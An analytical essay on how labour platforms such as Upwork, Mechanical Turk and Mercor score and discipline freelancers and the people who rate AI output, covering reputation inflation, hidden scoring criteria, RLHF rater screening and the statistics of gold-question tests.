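# Algorithmic Management of Freelancers and What It Implies for Human Oversight of AI Work

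## Freelance platforms and the people who rate AI output

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or remove workers, replacing some or all of a human manager's decisions. Researchers first described it on labour platforms, companies whose software connects workers with clients and sets the terms. Drivers and couriers are the most familiar platform workers, but designers, translators and programmers also find work this way, as do many of the people whose judgements are used to develop AI systems.

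Raters are paid to judge, rank or correct the output of an AI system, or to write criteria for it, and developers use the results to train and measure models. Reviewers, by contrast, check the work of an AI system already in use and approve, correct or stop it. Reviewing is one form of human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people can understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system does.

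### Three kinds of labour platform

*Digital Labor* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), a review of 143 research papers, defines both Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk as online intermediaries that connect clients with workers for tasks from data annotation to graphic design. This definition is too broad for examining who controls the worker.

Upwork is a marketplace. A client describes a job, freelancers send proposals, and the client chooses among them, usually after a look at their profiles, prices and past ratings. The freelancer is self-employed, deals with a particular client and can turn the job down. (Some AI developers hired early raters there.)

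Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a microtask site. On such sites, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, employers post small tasks at a set price, such as labelling the colours in a photograph or rewriting a sentence. Workers generally take tasks first come, first served, without an interview. Mechanical Turk calls the employers "requesters", and they know each worker only by a string of letters and numbers.

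Managed intermediaries include Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI, which operates the Outlier platform. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls these firms, along with DataAnnotation and Micro1, "labor middlemen." Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), written by the consultancy Oxford Economics, describes an arrangement in which the intermediary matches professionals to tasks that AI developers have requested, collects their work, and supplies it to the developers as a product.

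*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, describes the experience of a writer identified by the pseudonym Katya. She was one of dozens of workers Dzieza interviewed, according to Longreads. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. Mercor then offered her a contract, subject to a background check and monitoring software on her computer, and added her to a chat channel where several hundred people were already working. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

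The three kinds differ in what the client buys. Upwork clients buy the work of a person they have picked, Mechanical Turk clients buy a batch of answers, and an intermediary's clients buy a finished dataset produced by workers whom someone else judged good enough. The categories overlap. Privacy International groups Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, with the dedicated labelling firms but finds that it operates much as Mechanical Turk does, and Mercor began by matching overseas engineers with technology companies.

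### What algorithmic management covers

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a study of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. The study drew on interviews with 21 drivers and 12 passengers, 128 posts from drivers' forums, and 132 official blog posts and company communications. It defined the term as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" together with the institutional devices that support the algorithms in practice. At Uber and Lyft, software sent a driver a trip request with about fifteen seconds to accept it. Drivers accepted partly because of the rules around the software. Those with a low acceptance rate could lose access to the platform, and those with a high rate could qualify for guaranteed hourly pay.

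Lee and colleagues also found that many drivers rejected a request from a distant passenger when they could see other cars nearer the pick-up point and thought the assignment was a mistake. One driver drove 17 miles to pick up a passenger because they could see that no one else was closer.

Five years later, *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviewed the existing research and sorted what employers do with algorithms into six functions. The review builds on the labour scholar Richard Edwards's 1979 argument that employers control work by directing it, evaluating it and disciplining those who do it, and it assigns two functions to each of these. The examples below come from earlier studies collected in the review, so they may not match the platforms' current practice.

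| Function | What the employer uses software to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting (direction) | Display only some information and allow only some actions | Upwork's chat warned freelancers against taking work off the platform when someone typed words such as "Skype" or "email" |
| Recommending (direction) | Offer suggestions that prompt the decision the designer prefers | Uber suggested rest to drivers whose braking and acceleration looked erratic |
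| Recording (evaluation) | Gather detailed data on work, often in real time | Upwork tracked freelancers' availability and their activity over the past 90 days |
| Rating (evaluation) | Calculate a measure of performance, or predict future performance | Some online labour platforms limited access to jobs for contractors with low ratings |
| Replacing (discipline) | Remove weak performers quickly, even automatically, and bring in others | Upwork closed the accounts of freelancers who regularly sent proposals and won no projects |
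| Rewarding (discipline) | Give strong performers more work, better pay or promotion | Mechanical Turk gave more work to people who complied with its assignments |

Algorithmic management can still involve human managers. The overview article *Algorithmic Management* describes a scale by the sociologist Alex Wood. In "conditional" systems, human managers step in when the software prompts them; in "high" systems, the software runs without needing them; in "full" systems, they cannot intervene. Wood classed most known cases as conditional and ride-hailing as a rare example of high. Katya's project also had people in charge, with managers in a chat channel.

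### From a rater's choice to a changed model

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict text from a huge unlabelled collection, much of it from the web. This model can continue a sentence but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, many written by people, and after that on human feedback. The best-known form of human feedback training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

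For example, a rater might compare two chatbot answers to a user who asked whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these drugs, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B is warmer and shorter, and tells the user not to worry. The rater picks A. The resulting dataset entry consists of the question, the two answers and the rater's choice.

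Developers use many thousands of such records to train a second model, the reward model. Given a question and an answer, it produces a single number, *r*, which is supposed to be higher for answers that people would prefer. The usual way to connect these numbers with raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

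If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is one half. Suppose the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7. The formula then gives A about a 38% chance of being picked. The rater did pick A, so training adjusts the reward model to raise A's score and lower B's, and the adjustment is larger the less likely the model had rated that choice. Because the adjustment changes the model's general parameters, it also shifts the scores of similar answers. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model might start giving higher scores to medical answers that include warnings.

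The chatbot itself changes only after this. It generates new answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, since it could otherwise end up producing odd text that happens to score well. The rater who chose A never reads most of these new answers, which the reward model scores in her place.

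When a rater chooses response A in a plain comparison, her reasons aren't recorded. She may have chosen it because she knew the pharmacology, because it was longer, or because she guessed that whoever checked her work would choose it. Her choice has the same effect on training in each case.

### Rubrics and agents

According to 科技迷M's version of Dzieza's feature, such comparisons produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much practical work. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write down what a good one looks like.

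The product is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers, often with points. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the work to designing the bar exam. A rubric for summarising a lease might give five points for the correct notice period and three for the renewal deadline, and deduct five for including a clause that is not in the lease. Another model can then grade each attempt using the rubric, and the total serves as a training reward or a test score. Each task on Katya's project took hours. She wrote a question that a user might ask, then an ideal answer, then the criteria that made it ideal, and other workers checked the result. Developers can apply a rubric to every attempt a model makes at the task, whereas a comparison covers only two answers, so a criterion that the rubric's writer leaves out is missing each time.

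Workers also still rate finished conversations. Mercor next offered Katya work assessing chats between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She was to judge how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

Agents, AI systems that use software to carry out a task over many steps, require more from raters. A rater may have to follow a long record of actions and decide whether the result is correct and whether each step was acceptable. Workers also supply the examples that agents learn from, and Oxford Economics mentions recordings of people debugging code or switching between applications. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace human feedback in certain settings.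 In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs such environments.

### How many people do this work

The available figures come from parties with an interest in them, and they measure different things. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day. The weekly figure is the more cautious one.

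The number for Outlier is far larger. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the privacy group noyb's October 2026 statement announcing five complaints against Scale AI, says Outlier employs more than 900,000 freelance workers. A total that large probably counts people who have signed up, many of whom may do little or no work in a given week.

Oxford Economics estimated that data annotation directly supported about 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, in addition to 9,000 full-time jobs. The consultancy modelled this figure from Scale AI's data and its own estimate of the market's size, and corrected for people who work on several platforms. The figure covers the whole annotation industry, including people who label medical scans or images for driverless cars, so it overstates the number of American raters in the sense used here.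 It can't be added to the other two figures, which cover a different period and geography, and none of the three is a count of raters worldwide.

Oxford Economics surveyed 914 American workers on Outlier and found that 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce, and 94% had other professional or academic activities. The survey covers only one company's workers in one country, and that company published it. Privacy International describes a different workforce in Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, which does more routine labelling for much lower pay.

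This work has few buyers. 茄子, citing a report by The Information on a Mercor financial document, puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, with about 91% coming from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

### The argument from freelancers to reviewers

If companies come to hire reviewers as they now hire raters, experience with freelancers might show in advance what would go wrong. The argument for thinking so has four premises:

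1. The mechanisms of labour platforms discipline freelancers.
2. The same mechanisms govern raters.
3. This changes the judgements that raters give.
4. Reviewers of AI work whom companies hired in this way would oversee it less well.

Kellogg and colleagues use "discipline" for punishments and rewards that secure compliance, so they apply it only to replacing and rewarding. Here it means changing workers' conduct through the effect they expect on their future work. A freelancer who answers a client at midnight because a poor rating would mean fewer jobs next month is being disciplined in this sense, although nobody has removed her or paid her extra. Recording and rating can therefore discipline workers too, if workers expect the results to affect their future work. A score that a worker dislikes is discipline only if it changes what the worker does.

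Using the same terms for freelancers and raters does not show that findings about one group apply to the other. Clients on a marketplace can see a freelancer's reputation score, whereas an intermediary keeps its measure of a rater's quality inside the firm, and the two might affect people's behaviour differently. A rater can also be tired, anxious and badly paid and still pick the same answer, so evidence of poor working conditions does not establish that management changes raters' judgements. That claim is true only if some raters would choose a different response, or include a criterion they left out, under different management.

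Reviewing is a different job from rating, because a reviewer's mistake may let a particular payment or prescription go through, while a rater's mistake is combined with thousands of other judgements before it affects a model. "Less well" also needs a comparison between people of equal skill who check the same work, some of them under a platform's scores and removal rules and some not. Platform reviewers might do worse than salaried specialists simply because they know less about the subject, so comparing those two groups would not show the effect of algorithmic management.

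## Reputation scores on freelance marketplaces

A reputation score is a number, visible to clients, that summarises a freelancer's past jobs and client feedback. Upwork's version is the Job Success Score, a percentage shown on the freelancer's profile. It replaced a plain average of clients' star ratings. Upwork said it switched because the newer score had helped top performers win more contracts and gave clients a fuller picture of how freelancers differ.

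How a score is calculated matters for the first premise, that labour platforms' mechanisms discipline freelancers. A score can change what people do only if they have some idea, right or wrong, of what raises or lowers it.

### How Upwork calculates the Job Success Score

Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives a general formula:

Job Success Score = (successful outcomes − negative outcomes) / total outcomes

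A bad contract adds nothing to the count of successes and also cancels one of them. If all contracts count equally, a freelancer with nine good contracts and one bad one scores (9 − 1) / 10, or 80%. To reach 90%, she needs nineteen good contracts for every bad one.

Some contracts count more than others. Upwork says better-paid jobs have more influence on the score, whether they go well or badly. A long contract counts as an additional job for every 90 days with a payment, up to eight jobs in total. If one of the nine good contracts in the example ran long enough to count as eight, the score would be (16 − 1) / 17, or about 88%.

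Upwork usually leaves a contract out of the Job Success Score if the client gives no feedback. But if the client is still paying more than 90 days after the first payment, Upwork treats the client as satisfied even without a review. It also leaves out contracts whose last payment is more than 24 months old, and it ignores feedback from clients it has flagged for working badly with freelancers. Before November 2020, according to Upwork's *No feedback contracts no longer impact Job Success Score (JSS)*, a large number of contracts without feedback could lower a freelancer's score.

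Upwork recalculates the score every day for the previous 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three results. A contract that went wrong eight months ago lowers the 12- and 24-month figures but not the six-month one, so it can stop affecting the displayed score fairly quickly if the freelancer's recent work is good. According to Upwork's *When will I get a JSS*, newcomers receive a score once they have two contract outcomes within 24 months and have worked for two clients. Upwork previously required four projects (*Job Success Score Update*, 2023).

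Upwork describes a Job Success Score of 90% or more as excellent and warns that freelancers below 79% may find it hard to win new projects. These scores are closer than they look because bad contracts are subtracted from good ones. If all contracts count equally and each is either good or bad, 90% allows one bad contract in twenty and 79% allows about one in ten. To earn the Top Rated badge, according to Upwork's *Top Rated and Rising Talent*, a freelancer needs a score of at least 90% in 13 of the last 16 weeks, a strong earnings history and a first project more than 90 days ago. The higher Top Rated Plus badge also requires large contracts, which Upwork defines by category, such as $10,000 in accounting and $20,000 in customer support. A high score also raises a profile's place in search results, according to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*.

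### What freelancers can and cannot see

A freelancer on Upwork can open a page that shows her current score and what helped or hurt it on each contract, but not her earlier scores. Upwork doesn't disclose how much extra weight a well-paid job carries or how many stars make an outcome negative. Neither side can read the other's review until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed. The score updates daily, however, so a client's feedback may affect it before the freelancer can read it, as Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* warns clients.

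Upwork no longer asks clients for private ratings, which were the best-known hidden input to its freelancer scores. According to an older Upwork help page, clients used to fill in a private form as well as the public one, saying why the contract ended and how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend the freelancer. Freelancers could not see the answers, which counted towards their scores. Upwork's *How to view and share your feedback from clients* now states that only public feedback counts, and that the company dropped private ratings because freelancers and clients had found them confusing. Clients may still leave a private note, but the freelancer can read it and it doesn't affect the score. (Upwork's guide to the score still attributes one of its warning symbols to differences between private and public feedback, presumably because that text is left over from the old system.) Criticism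 of the score as a product of secret ratings is therefore out of date.

### Why ratings drift upwards

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large, unnamed online labour market where the share of workers receiving a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. To test whether workers had simply improved, they compared the stars with other signs of what clients thought.

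The platform had begun to collect private feedback in the hope that clients would be more candid. Over the same period and for the same jobs, average private scores fell while public scores rose. Of the clients who reported privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave that worker four or more stars in public, while almost no clients rated a worker well in private and poorly in public.

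Filippas and colleagues also compared star ratings with written comments. They trained a model to predict ratings from comments written early in the period, then applied it to later ones. The comments became somewhat more positive, but the ratings rose much more. Clients who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The economists estimate that more than half of the rise in ratings came from clients lowering their standards. This estimate is too low if clients also became more generous in their comments.

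One explanation for rising ratings is that clients are reluctant to give bad ones. A client may fear an angry reply, or may just not want to damage someone's livelihood over one disappointing job. As more workers receive five stars, four stars begin to look like a warning. Giving four then does more damage than it used to, so fewer clients are willing to do it, and five-star ratings become even more common.

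A change on the platform allowed them to test this. After ten months of collecting private ratings, the platform began showing their averages to prospective clients. It released the ratings in batches so that workers could not normally tell which client had given which score, and clients had little reason to fear retaliation. Private scores nevertheless began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The difference was that a low private score could now hurt the worker. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but a sudden improvement in the work should have affected the comments as well.

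Filippas and colleagues conclude that there is an "inherent tension between ratings being consequential and ratings being informative." This tension is a problem for Upwork's removal of private ratings. The change makes the Job Success Score easier to understand, but the score now relies on public stars, which clients have the most reason to inflate.

### Hidden criteria and the "invisible cage"

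One platform responded to inflated ratings by hiding how it scored people. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) reports more than three years of research there, based on interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user. Hatim Rahman, a management scholar at Northwestern University, calls the platform by a pseudonym, TalentFinder, in his 2024 book. His findings do not necessarily describe Upwork's current score.

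According to *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a blog post about the research, the platform used a simple scoring system when Rahman joined. It based freelancers' scores on their project ratings and gave more weight to higher-value projects. Nearly everyone had close to five stars, so the platform's software could not use the ratings to tell good matches from poor ones. The platform then introduced an algorithm with undisclosed criteria, and far fewer freelancers received the highest scores.

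Freelancers could not work out why their scores rose, fell or stayed the same at the end of projects, and even those whose scores had not changed were anxious. Rahman reports that one of the most successful compared it to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria: "how are you supposed to improve?" Rahman was surprised that the top performers understood the system no better than others did. Those who thought they had found the formula had trouble confirming it, because the algorithm had changed or other people's experience contradicted theirs. Freelancers could not appeal their scores or get an explanation.

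Some freelancers experimented to see what would raise their scores, while others restricted what they did on the platform. Rahman found that the choice depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their scores had recently dropped. According to the blog post, highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment after a drop to recover the lost points. If their scores had not dropped, they tended to cut back, which makes sense because another project could do little to improve a score near the top of the scale and might lower it.

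The two accounts of the study differ on freelancers who moved clients off the platform. The blog post treats this as a way of restricting activity, while Rahman's own summary attributes it to freelancers who depended on the platform and had seen their scores fall, even though moving clients could lead to suspension. Those who depended on the platform less looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients. Both accounts treat dependence and a recent fall in score as central, so these findings are safer to rely on than any exact matching of types of freelancer to types of behaviour.

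Rahman calls this form of control an "invisible cage", in which workers cannot predict the criteria for success or how those criteria will change. He contrasts it with the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", in which rational rules confine people. Workers can plan around known rules, even harsh ones. A Lyft driver who knows that she will lose her guaranteed pay if she refuses too many trips can decide whether a distant passenger is worth the drive. Freelancers on the platform Rahman studied could not make that calculation. In his doctoral dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman described their behaviour as "superstitious reactivity" because they could never verify whether anything they did had affected their scores.

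Hidden criteria can therefore pressure people to change their behavior without directing them toward what the platform wants. When people know the rule, they do more of what the platform rewards. On the platform Rahman studied, freelancers changed their behavior based on guesses, and some of the changes, such as taking clients elsewhere, cost the platform money.

The current Job Success Score falls between the two. Upwork publishes the main factors in the score and announces at least some changes to them, so a freelancer knows that long contracts help and that a bad result on a large contract hurts, but not how much either affects her score.

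### Why a platform might prefer secrecy

The strongest reason to keep a scoring method secret is that people exploit scores they understand. Rahman points to sellers on Amazon and eBay who pay for favourable reviews, and he found that freelancers could easily game the original rating on the platform he studied. If a platform reveals that five small contracts count for more than one large one, freelancers will favour small contracts.

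In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, Rahman speculated that platforms favour opacity partly because it limits their exposure to lawsuits. Contract terms can also protect the platform. Rahman's *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024) quotes a clause that let TalentFinder remove any feedback that, in its sole judgement, "negatively affects our marketplace", with no obligation to remove anything. The platform could delete a rating that was bad for business while disclaiming responsibility for checking whether ratings were accurate. None of the people Rahman interviewed mentioned having read the terms.

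Platforms need to tell freelancers apart, but that doesn't justify this much secrecy. A platform can publish what goes into a score and keep the exact weights private, as Upwork does, and it can let freelancers challenge a score without revealing the formula.

### What scores do for newcomers

Without scores, clients would have little information for choosing among strangers, and they might avoid anyone without a record. The economist Amanda Pallais tested how much a first record helps a freelancer in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), a field experiment on oDesk, the marketplace that later became Upwork. She advertised data-entry jobs, hired 952 of the applicants at random, and publicly evaluated their work. She then compared their later careers on the site with those of the applicants she had not hired.

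Inexperienced workers benefited most clearly. Over the next two months, those Pallais had hired were more likely to find other jobs and earned nearly three times as much as similar applicants in the control group. Because Pallais chose whom to hire at random, skill at spotting talent cannot explain the difference. Practice could explain it, but a few hours of data entry teach very little. Pallais also gave some workers a brief, uninformative evaluation and others a detailed account of their performance. The detailed evaluations also improved later employment on average, which shows that clients were using the information.

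The experiment is good evidence that public feedback can help freelancers get work when clients would otherwise pass them over. It predates the Job Success Score and covers simple, low-paid work, so the effect may be a different size for, say, a lawyer on Upwork today. The experiment also helps explain why a freelancer might offer a client a discount in return for five stars. The discount may be worth the money if one completed job and a few lines of feedback can make such a difference to a beginner's income.

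### How freelancers manage their scores

Online workers interviewed for *Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia et al., 2023) had accepted lower payments in exchange for good reviews, according to the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies. The paper examines how workers manage algorithmic scores and whether the scores only constrain them or leave them some freedom. The researchers recommend that platforms make scores less prominent on profiles and let freelancers present other evidence of their quality.

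Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022) describes a wider set of tactics, documented by Rahman and the management scholar Lindsey Cameron. Rahman spent four years as a worker and client on a freelance site that they call FindWork, and Cameron spent three on a ride-hailing platform. They also interviewed workers and customers, and had access to anonymised messages between FindWork's freelancers and clients during projects.

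Freelancers could do the most to protect their ratings before a job began. They could question clients to judge whether they were likely to leave a low rating, and some demanded five stars as a condition of taking the work. Once the job was under way, they offered discounts for high ratings, or asked a trusted client to divide one project into several contracts so that each would get its own review. Freelancers who sensed that a job was going badly might cancel it and give up the pay, since a cancelled job could not earn a low rating. After receiving a low rating, they could do little except dispute it or rate the client badly in return, and neither was likely to help.

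Some of this is ordinary business sense, such as learning to spot a difficult client. But splitting a contract or buying a review raises the score without giving future clients new information about the work. Upwork forbids clients to accept free or reduced work in return for good feedback. It has also limited the effect of refunds. If a freelancer returns all the money, the client's written review stays off her profile, but the feedback still counts towards her score.

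A poor review doesn't always do lasting damage. In *Bad Client Feedback on Digital Labor Platforms*, Gussek, Thatcher and Wiesche (2024) analysed 1,712 Upwork profiles and identified five combinations of characteristics found among successful freelancers with negative reviews. The characteristics included communication skills and complete profile information. The analysis doesn't show that a freelancer who copied these profiles would recover from a bad review.

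Scores may also be losing some of their influence over hiring. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' profiles, education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired in the job categories most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became a better predictor. Together, the signals that weakened kept most of their predictive power, and the combined figure doesn't show how much ratings alone lost.

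### How far scores discipline freelancers

The first premise holds for scores, at least for conduct around the work. Freelancers choose clients, set prices, divide contracts and abandon jobs with their scores in mind. None of these studies measured whether scores also change how they translate, design or write code. They probably do sometimes, since doing what a client wants is an easy way to please him, but freelancers who work without a platform have the same incentive. A platform adds a single score that every prospective client sees and that one unhappy client can lower.

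Reputation scores put more pressure on some freelancers than on others. Rahman's evidence suggests that the pressure is greater for people who rely on the platform and have recently lost points, and Pallais's results suggest that beginners stand to gain unusually much from a first good review. A freelancer with steady clients elsewhere can more easily ignore a bad month.

Most of the evidence about freelancers' behaviour comes from interviews and observation. These methods are good for discovering tactics that people would rather keep quiet. They can show that scores change what some freelancers do, but not how many freelancers they influence. Rahman's study has the advantage of covering a change in the scoring system, but it had no comparison group still using the old one. *Reputation Inflation* provides the best-measured change in behaviour, though among clients, who gave higher private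 ratings once those ratings could affect somebody's work.

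## Quality scores for people who rate AI output

A quality score is an intermediary's internal measure of how good a rater's work is. Like a freelancer's reputation score, it can affect who gets more work, but it is based on weaker evidence. A client who hires a designer can usually tell whether the finished logo is useful. When a rater prefers one chatbot answer to another, there is often no known correct choice, which is why the company wants her judgement. To score her, the company has to compare her choice with an answer key, other raters' choices or the opinion of someone it trusts more, and any of these can be wrong.

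### Upwork freelancers in early human feedback training

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They recruited raters through Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New raters did paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

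After that, 10 to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. They treated the agreement rates as "crude measures of quality" and also used disagreements to teach raters through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. They dismissed the lowest performers.

A year later, OpenAI was moving from hiring on a marketplace to hiring through an intermediary. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that answered questions by browsing the web. The project began with ten Upwork freelancers, then added 46 people through Surge AI, and those 46 supplied about three-quarters of the data. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Five contractors produced about half of the data.

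*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked chatbot answers, wrote replies to delicate requests, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers chose candidates partly by how closely their flags and rankings matched the researchers' own, and graded the written replies out of 7. They looked for roughly 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

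Nineteen of these raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, two were neutral, and all nineteen were glad to have done the work. The survey missed everyone who had failed the screening and about half of those who had passed, so its results are probably skewed in the project's favor.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose raters by their writing. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers, and writing was easier to spot-check than their ratings. About half of the roughly 30 regular raters came from Upwork and were paid by the hour, while the rest came from Mechanical Turk and were paid per task. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of a week's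 comparisons, partly because their pay encouraged quicker conversations. The pay system therefore affected whose preferences the model learned.

| Project | Source of raters | Basis of pay | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | Hourly | About 73% with researchers, 72% between raters |
| Nakano and colleagues | Upwork, Surge AI | Hourly | 74% with researchers, 73% between raters |
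| Ouyang and colleagues | Upwork, Scale AI | Not given in the appendix on raters | 72.6% between raters |
| Bai and colleagues | Upwork, Mechanical Turk | Hourly on Upwork, per task on Mechanical Turk | About 63% with researchers |

These figures are better than they may look beside the 50% agreement that random choices between two answers would produce. If every comparison had one right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 72% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 83% of the time. When Stiennon and colleagues tested themselves on one set of summaries, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time.

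The same projects give reasons to doubt that raters who agree more are better raters. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not make their reward model more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues also used a second group of raters, whom they had not screened. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did, though the two groups may not have faced equally hard comparisons. At Anthropic, people who often raised difficult topics with the model tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two answers to a difficult question.

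Much less is public about how developers choose raters now. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, covers OpenAI's hiring for InstructGPT in some detail but found no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Accounts of current scoring come mostly from workers. The largest account used here is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. It draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so the report is better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

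### Approval rates on Mechanical Turk

The simplest quality measure is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could approve or reject each piece of work, and workers were not paid for rejected work. Other requesters then used the approval rate to decide who could see their tasks. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) required a rate above 90%, at least 50 approved tasks, and Amazon's "Masters" qualification. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), in which people played a game with a language model and then judged its moves, required 98% and 1,000 tasks.

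A single requester can push a worker with a good record below a 98% approval threshold. Suppose a worker has 1,000 approvals and no rejections when one requester rejects a batch of 30 tasks. Her rate falls to 1,000/1,030, or 97.1%, and she can no longer see jobs that require 98%. She needs another 470 approvals in a row to get back to 98%, all from requesters with lower thresholds, who may also pay less.

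The rate was fair only if the requesters who set it were fair. Krista Pawloski, a long-time worker on the site, writes in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, her 2026 article for the magazine In These Times, that requesters could deny that someone had done a job and refuse to pay without repercussions. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists mass rejections of finished work among the problems that workers brought to her. Both women organised for Turkopticon, which campaigned for the site's workers, so they had heard more about abuses than about ordinary transactions.

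Turkopticon gave workers a response to the approval rate by letting them rate requesters. Lily Irani and Six Silberman built it as a class project in 2008, and workers later took over running it and collected more than half a million reviews. A worker could look up requesters before accepting a task and avoid those who often rejected good work. The reviews could not restore a worker's approval rate, but they made the rating system less one-sided.

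Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, about a month after announcing the decision. Workers who had built up years of approved work there now have little use for that record when looking for tasks elsewhere. Other platforms still use approval rates. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) recruited people through the research platform Prolific to compare chatbot answers and required an approval rate of at least 99%. Candidates then had to score above 80% on ten test examples.

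### Test items

A test item, also called a gold question, is a task whose answer researchers or senior staff have settled in advance. They mix a small set of these into the ordinary queue, where raters should be unable to recognise them, and count how often each rater's answers match their own. A rater who scores above the pass mark keeps working or earns a bonus, while one who scores below it may have to retrain or may lose access to the project.

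*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early use of the method in human feedback training. Scale slipped benchmark tasks into freelancers' work and kept a running estimate of each person's reliability. The researchers discarded data from workers who did badly.

How well this works depends on the number of items and the quality of the key. Take a test of 20 items with two options each and a pass mark of 17. If a rater matches the key with probability *p* on each item, independently of the others, her chance of passing is:

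P(pass) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed over *k* = 17, 18, 19, 20

Someone who flips a coin passes about once in 800 attempts, so the test is very good at catching people who don't read the answers. It is much worse at telling good raters from mediocre ones. A rater who is right 90% of the time fails 13% of the time, and one who is right 75% of the time passes 23% of the time. The better rater would fail a ten-item test that requires nine correct answers, as in *Trust or Escalate*, 26% of the time.

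A longer test reduces this kind of bad luck. With 100 items and a pass mark of 85, the 90% rater fails about 4% of the time and the 75% rater passes about 1% of the time.

Mistakes in the key do far more damage. Suppose four of the 20 fixed answers are wrong. The 90% rater still matches the 16 good ones nine times in ten, but she matches a wrong one only when she makes a mistake herself, one time in ten. Her expected score drops from 18 to 14.8, and she fails 92% of the time. Adding items makes this worse. With 100 items, 20 of which have wrong answers, she would almost never pass. A rater who had learned to predict the key's answers, including the wrong ones, nine times in ten would fail only 13% of the time. Raters who want to stay on such a project therefore have a reason to predict the key's answer instead of choosing the better one.

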